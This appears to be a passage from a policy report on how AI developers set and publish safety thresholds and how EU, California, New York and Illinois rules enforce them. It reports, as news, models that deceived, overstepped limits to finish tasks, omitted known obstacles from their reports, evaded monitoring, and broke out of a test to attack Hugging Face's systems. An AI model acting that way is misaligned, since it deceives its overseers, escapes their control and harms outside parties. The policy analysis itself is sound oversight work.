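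Comparing a new model with an older one saves effort, and it fixes the standard before the new model is tested, because the older model's results are already on record. It also makes each verdict depend on the one before. Less than six weeks after the Opus 5 card, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Opus 5 had not changed, but the rating that supported its release had become less reliable. A developer that relies on comparison should therefore reconsider the later verdict whenever it revises the earlier one, as the EU Code in effect requires when a reference model stops meeting the conditions.

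### Google's alert threshold

Google reports on some models in a separate document organised around its Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four kinds of risk: weapons, cyberattacks, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation. It also describes an exploratory approach to misalignment.

According to ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms and policies, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the company's alert threshold for cyberattacks, but Google stated that the model had not reached the critical capability level and that safeguards remained active. Google therefore had a criterion, which the model met, but judged on other grounds that it had not reached the more serious threshold.

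Google did not break its own rules by doing this. An alert threshold is supposed to be below the dangerous level, so that the company has time to look more closely before a model gets there. But Google's critical level for cyberattacks, at least in the September 2025 framework, depends on an undefined amount of harm, so no one outside Google knows the standard for the decision that follows an alert. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also crossed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. If successive models keep triggering alerts, the alerts no longer help to tell them apart, and Google would need to state what further evidence would show that a model had reached the critical level.

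According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Google published the current version of its framework on 17 April 2026. The framework's critical capability levels were therefore public months before the company released its Gemini 4 models.

### Safety margins

In these cases, developers showed their safety margins more through decisions than through numbers. Google set its alert threshold below the critical level. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards when it could not yet rule out a Critical rating, and Anthropic put biological safeguards on Fable although it judged the model to be below CB-2. All three choices were cautious, but an outsider cannot tell from them how far a model was from the limit.

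Under the EU Code, signatories must explain their safety margins to the AI Office, but their public summaries may state that a model is acceptable without showing how close it came to the limit. One more sentence would be enough to show this. It could state, for example, that a model scored 45% on a named test, that the cut-off was 60%, and that better testing methods had added up to ten points in the past.

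### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, blamed poor results in alignment testing. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model was more likely than its predecessors to deceive and to overstep its limits to finish a task.

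The decision is good evidence that test results can stop a release, even when it is scheduled and competitors are close behind, but much weaker evidence that a criterion stated in advance stopped this one.

OpenAI had published the kinds of test involved. The GPT-6 Astra card of 3 September includes tests of whether the model deceives users about its coding or a broken search tool, and of whether it respects warnings and other restrictions. Those match the two failings that Jain described. But neither of OpenAI's frameworks gives a pass mark. The Preparedness Framework has no threshold for alignment, and the newer framework attaches no scores to its loss-of-control tiers. The card describes "blocking" evaluations for internal use but does not state what result would block a model. OpenAI may have written down a pass mark before testing GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders had no way to know what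 it was.

OpenAI was also changing its tests at the time. On 22 September, six days before the announcement, it added a note to the GPT-6 Astra card saying that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and it published that model's results on the new versions in an appendix. This is a good way to handle a changed test because readers can compare the same model's results on both versions. For GPT-6.1 Astra, readers do not know the scores or which version of the tests produced them.

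Jain's comparison with previous models suggests one possible standard, that a new model should be no worse than the last. If that was the standard, OpenAI did not apply it strictly afterwards. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and better at evading monitoring in some tests. OpenAI released it anyway. The company may have had sound reasons, since a small decline on one measure is different from a general tendency to deceive. A published standard would have let readers see why one model failed and the other passed. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), issued on 26 October for another model in the 6.1 series, GPT-6.1 Terra, reports on alignment tests with the same names. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer releases a model, not when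 it withholds one.

Jackson gave OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" but argued that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The missing standard strengthens that argument, because a company that stops a release without publishing its standard can lower it for the next model and nobody outside would be able to tell.

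## Enforcement and proposals for state-set standards, May to December 2026

Outsiders never learned what pass mark, if any, GPT-6.1 Astra had failed to reach, but regulators may be able to get this kind of information. The EU's AI Office can now demand a developer's internal documents and fine it for refusing, and California's Attorney General can issue subpoenas. Both would find it harder to penalise a developer for writing a vague criterion or for choosing one after a test. During 2026, a New York senator and California's government proposed that the state set the standard instead. Neither the New York bills nor the California governor's summary of his state's proposals includes a requirement to set a criterion before testing.

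### The AI Office's powers since 2 August

The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began as planned on 2 August 2026. Developers' duties had already applied for a year, but until August the Commission could not investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, had entered into force six days before these powers began, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The delay did not directly affect Articles 91 to 93, which contain the powers over general-purpose models,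 as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted while legislators were still negotiating.

The AI Office can now request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, and require a developer to correct a failing or reduce a risk. In serious cases it can request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's newsletter. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, and would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

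These powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, and refusing a request for information can itself bring a fine, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports. The powers therefore apply to Meta even though it did not sign the Code.

The hypothetical developer raised its cut-off from 60% to 75% after its model scored 63%. The AI Office could ask the developer for both cut-offs and the dates of the change and the test. It could also run the virology test itself, under conditions it chose. The developer would gain nothing by keeping its cut-off in an internal test plan instead of its framework.

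Vague tiers are harder to punish, because the Code is voluntary and the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act, which never mentions tiers. If a signatory defined tier 2 as "meaningful help to a novice" and gave no way to measure it, the AI Office could object that the tier does not meet Measure 4.1 and that the company can't rely on the Code to show compliance. To impose a fine, the Commission would still have to show that the company had failed to assess or mitigate systemic risk as the Act requires. It could try to make the same case against a company that moved a cut-off after testing, citing the Code's stated objective, but nobody has tested that argument.

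The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if these don't resolve its concerns, according to WSGR Data Advisor. Dialogue is a sensible way to settle what "measurable" means for a particular test, but if the answer stays private, other developers can't learn from it and the public can't tell whether the AI Office accepted a loose definition. No formal request or fine over a developer's acceptance criteria appears to have become public by early December.

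Staffing may also limit what the AI Office does. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### The attorneys general, and New York's new office

In California, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. From January 2027, New York's Attorney General will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Three violations could therefore cost a company up to $3 million in California and $7 million in New York, both far below the largest possible EU fine.

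New York's penalty clause, restated in a later bill (New York State Senate, 2026), applies when a large developer fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a forbidden misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. An imprecise threshold is not clearly any of these. An attorney general could argue that a framework without a usable threshold is not a "compliant document", but that argument depends on the stricter reading of the threshold clause. A subpoena like the one California served on OpenAI in September could uncover an unpublished cut-off and its date, but SB 53 would not then require the developer to write a better one.

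A complaint in September 2026 shows that a missing risk tier is easier to challenge than a vague one. The Midas Project, which had accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex in February, alleged that the company had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Beatrice Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had promised in its Frontier Governance Framework to assess each new model and assign it risk tiers. But OpenAI had published no tier for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

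OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied, and that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. This is a fairly good answer for cyberattacks, because OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical under the older framework, and that threshold is worded almost identically to Tier 3 in the new one. But the older framework has no category for loss of control, so readers cannot work out the missing tier from the published rating. If OpenAI assigned a tier for that risk, SB 53 required it to summarise the result in its transparency report, and if it did not, it apparently failed to follow its own framework.

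The complaint concerns only whether OpenAI completed a step it had promised, so it does not depend on technical claims about what a model can do. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune about SB 53, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will have rulemaking authority under the final RAISE Act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary. Neither attorney general has this authority. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that the office may adopt rules as needed to implement the Act. Since the Act requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles its thresholds, the office could adopt a rule that a description is detailed only if it names the test, the conditions for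 running it and the cut-off score.

A rule that developers must choose the cut-off before testing would have a weaker legal basis, because the Act imposes no duty about timing that the rule could implement. The office might achieve something similar through transparency reports. These must summarise risk assessments conducted "pursuant to" the developer's framework, so the office could require each report to identify the dated version used. A developer that changed its cut-off between the test and the release would then have to disclose that there were two versions.

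### An attack that nobody had to report

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and attacked Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily, and within days Anthropic and Meta reported that some of their models had also broken out, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). California's disclosure rules did not apply. State officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

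The definition of a "critical safety incident" explains why. In New York's version, which the New York State Senate modelled on California's, most qualifying incidents involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but this counts only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and does not occur in a test meant to provoke it. A break-in that exposes another company's data but injures nobody probably falls outside the definition, so the same attack in 2027 would probably go unreported in New York too.

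The duty to report thus depends mainly on harm that has already happened. A model can demonstrate the ability that a threshold describes, on a real company's computers, without its developer having to report that the model has reached the threshold. The transparency report does not fill this gap because it is due only when the developer releases the model. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but New York exempts these summaries from public disclosure. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have handled this better because it required developers to report a model's first crossing of a threshold as an incident within 15 days.

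In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin describes it as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law, which it had once opposed. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor such models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face attack but would not affect how OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable. OpenAI gave up little by proposing a narrow rule about a kind of incident it had just suffered.

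Pho reports that Senator Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the stronger SB 1047 instead of vetoing it. He has a point, because SB 1047 would have required OpenAI to write a testing procedure before training these models, though it would not have barred the company from testing them. After the attack, the Attorney General could have compared what happened with the procedure OpenAI had written before it had any results.

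### Which standards would the state set?

By the end of 2026, several American measures went beyond requiring developers to publish a framework, but most of those enacted concerned outside checks on developers, not the standard for acceptable risk.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main change | Must a criterion come before testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Law, signed July 2026 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | No |
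| California, SB 813 | Law | Voluntary assessments by verifiers that the state designates | No |
| California, AB 1405 | Law, with a registry from 2029 | Registration and independence rules for AI auditors | No |
| California, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | Recommendations of November 2026 | Baseline standards set by the state, with independent testing | Not in the governor's summary |
| New York, S10456 | Bill introduced in May 2026 | Minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 | Not in the bill, but regulators could add it |
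| New York, S10373 | Bill introduced in May 2026 | Yearly outside verification | No |

New York's proposals came from Senator Andrew Gounardes, who had sponsored the RAISE Act. S10456, which he introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) on 15 May, would require the office in the Department of Financial Services to adopt minimum standards for frameworks by 1 July 2028. The standards would have to "prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". This would bring back, in another form, the idea behind a ban on unreasonable risk that Hochul and the legislature had removed two months earlier. A court would have applied the ban to each release, whereas regulators would use the new standard to decide what every framework must contain.

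The bill leaves the content of the rules to the office, which would have to consult developers, academics, civil society and the Attorney General, and review the rules every year. It would also have to consider the laws of other jurisdictions, so it could borrow the EU Code's requirement that tiers be measurable. A rule requiring developers to fix their cut-offs before testing would fit the bill's purpose well, and the office would have firmer authority to make it than under the present Act. But the bill does not require such a rule, and the office could meet the deadline by requiring only clearer descriptions of each threshold.

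The companion bill, S10373, would require a large developer to hire an outside verifier every year to report whether it had complied with its framework and where the framework needed "additional clarity and detail" for anyone to judge compliance. California's legislators dropped a similar provision from SB 53 in 2025, under which auditors would have listed unclear passages. A verifier could report that tier 2 names no test, but the bill would not require the developer to rewrite that passage. The verifier would have access to unredacted documents and would publish a summary of its report. Developers could choose their own verifiers until 2029, when the state would begin requiring accredited ones.

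California's proposals go furthest. According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to develop recommendations on mandatory verification and emergency shutdowns. The state's Government Operations Agency consulted four outside experts and published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, two months after the order.

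The summary in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) calls for the state, "not companies themselves", to set baseline standards for all AI companies. Companies would also have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency, and could cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors.

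A state standard would have an advantage over any company's framework because it would already exist when a developer began training a later model, and the developer could not change it after a disappointing result. But this works only if the standard specifies what result is unacceptable. If it merely required every company to have "clear thresholds", the hypothetical developer could still choose 60% or 75%.

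Independent testing at every stage of training creates dated evidence of what a developer knew when it chose its cut-off, such as an outside tester's record that an unfinished model scored 58%. But it also gives the developer more results earlier, so a developer that sets its cut-off shortly before the final test may already have seen some of the evidence. This makes it more important to settle the criterion at the start.

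These are recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide whether to act on them. Moses notes that California bills ordinarily take effect the following January unless two thirds of legislators agree to treat them as urgent. Moses also notes that the federal government, whose Department of Justice has a task force that targets state AI laws, would oppose any binding safety requirement.

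### Auditors without a standard

SB 813 and AB 1405, both now law, create a system for checking AI companies before the state has decided what those companies must achieve. Under SB 813, California will designate independent verification organisations, and the criteria for choosing them are due by 1 May 2027. A developer can volunteer for an assessment, which counts as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" its liability if someone sues over harm. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence, but does not require developers to hire one.

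A California State Assembly analysis of what appears to be an earlier version of SB 813 describes minimum standards, for checking whether a model meets existing California law, and advanced standards, which reflect emerging best practice. An auditor applying the minimum standards could not object to a cut-off chosen after testing, because SB 53 allows it. Advanced standards could eventually treat a criterion dated before testing as good practice, and a developer might accept that in return for a stronger position in court.

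Illinois made audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July; it takes effect in January 2027 and requires yearly audits from 2028, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). In the version the state Senate passed, the duty to publish a framework also begins in 2028. The maximum penalties match New York's.

Illinois added nothing to California's rules on acceptance criteria. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in that Senate version, repeats the clause on "defining and assessing thresholds", requires only an account of how a developer "approaches" it, and allows the same 30 days to publish a material change. It differs from California's rules in requiring that an auditor have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions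 of published documents.

The hypothetical developer's auditor could therefore see that the model scored 63% on 27 February and that the company raised the cut-off on 2 March. If the developer published the change with a justification by 1 April, the auditor might have to conclude that it had complied. The audit would be more useful if the developer's transparency report had implied that the 75% cut-off was set before the result was known, because the auditor also checks compliance with the ban on misleading statements. Unlike the verifier in New York's S10373, the Illinois auditor has no express duty to identify where a framework is too vague to check.

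Federal legislators are considering a related system. The "Great American AI Act", a bipartisan discussion draft, would require the federal government to license the organisations that audit large developers, according to DLA Piper.

### How much detail should the state demand?

In *Trust but Verify*, published in November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) at the Carnegie Endowment and other institutions advise California on putting SB 53 into practice. They list the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will "ground how California manages risks for years to come". They defend the "trust but verify" approach behind the law, but write that SB 53 should not be the last step. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the 2025 report that proposed this approach and has since joined Anthropic.

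They argue that the design should be left to developers because companies hold much of the technical expertise and a rule adopted too early may entrench an ineffective policy. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the California, New York and Illinois laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. There is also a political argument. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by CSIS, another Washington think tank, found that the strictest state bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

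GPT-6.2 Astra has already completed the UK institute's whole Zero Energy test. If New York wrote a cut-off on that test into a regulation for 2028, the cut-off would probably be useless before the regulation took effect. A yearly review would not keep up with developers that release new models every few weeks.

A regulator that lets developers choose the cut-off score can still require them to put it in writing. Without a written cut-off, an outside body can confirm that a model scored 63% but not whether that score was acceptable. Officials could require a named test, its conditions and a cut-off without knowing which cut-off is right.

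The argument from expertise is even weaker on timing. A state could let each developer choose its own test and cut-off, and require only that it file a dated copy of both with a regulator before it has any results from the model. The developer could add or tighten criteria at any time, but could loosen them only for the next model. This rule would not go out of date when a test did, and the filed copy could stay confidential where publishing it would help someone misuse the model.
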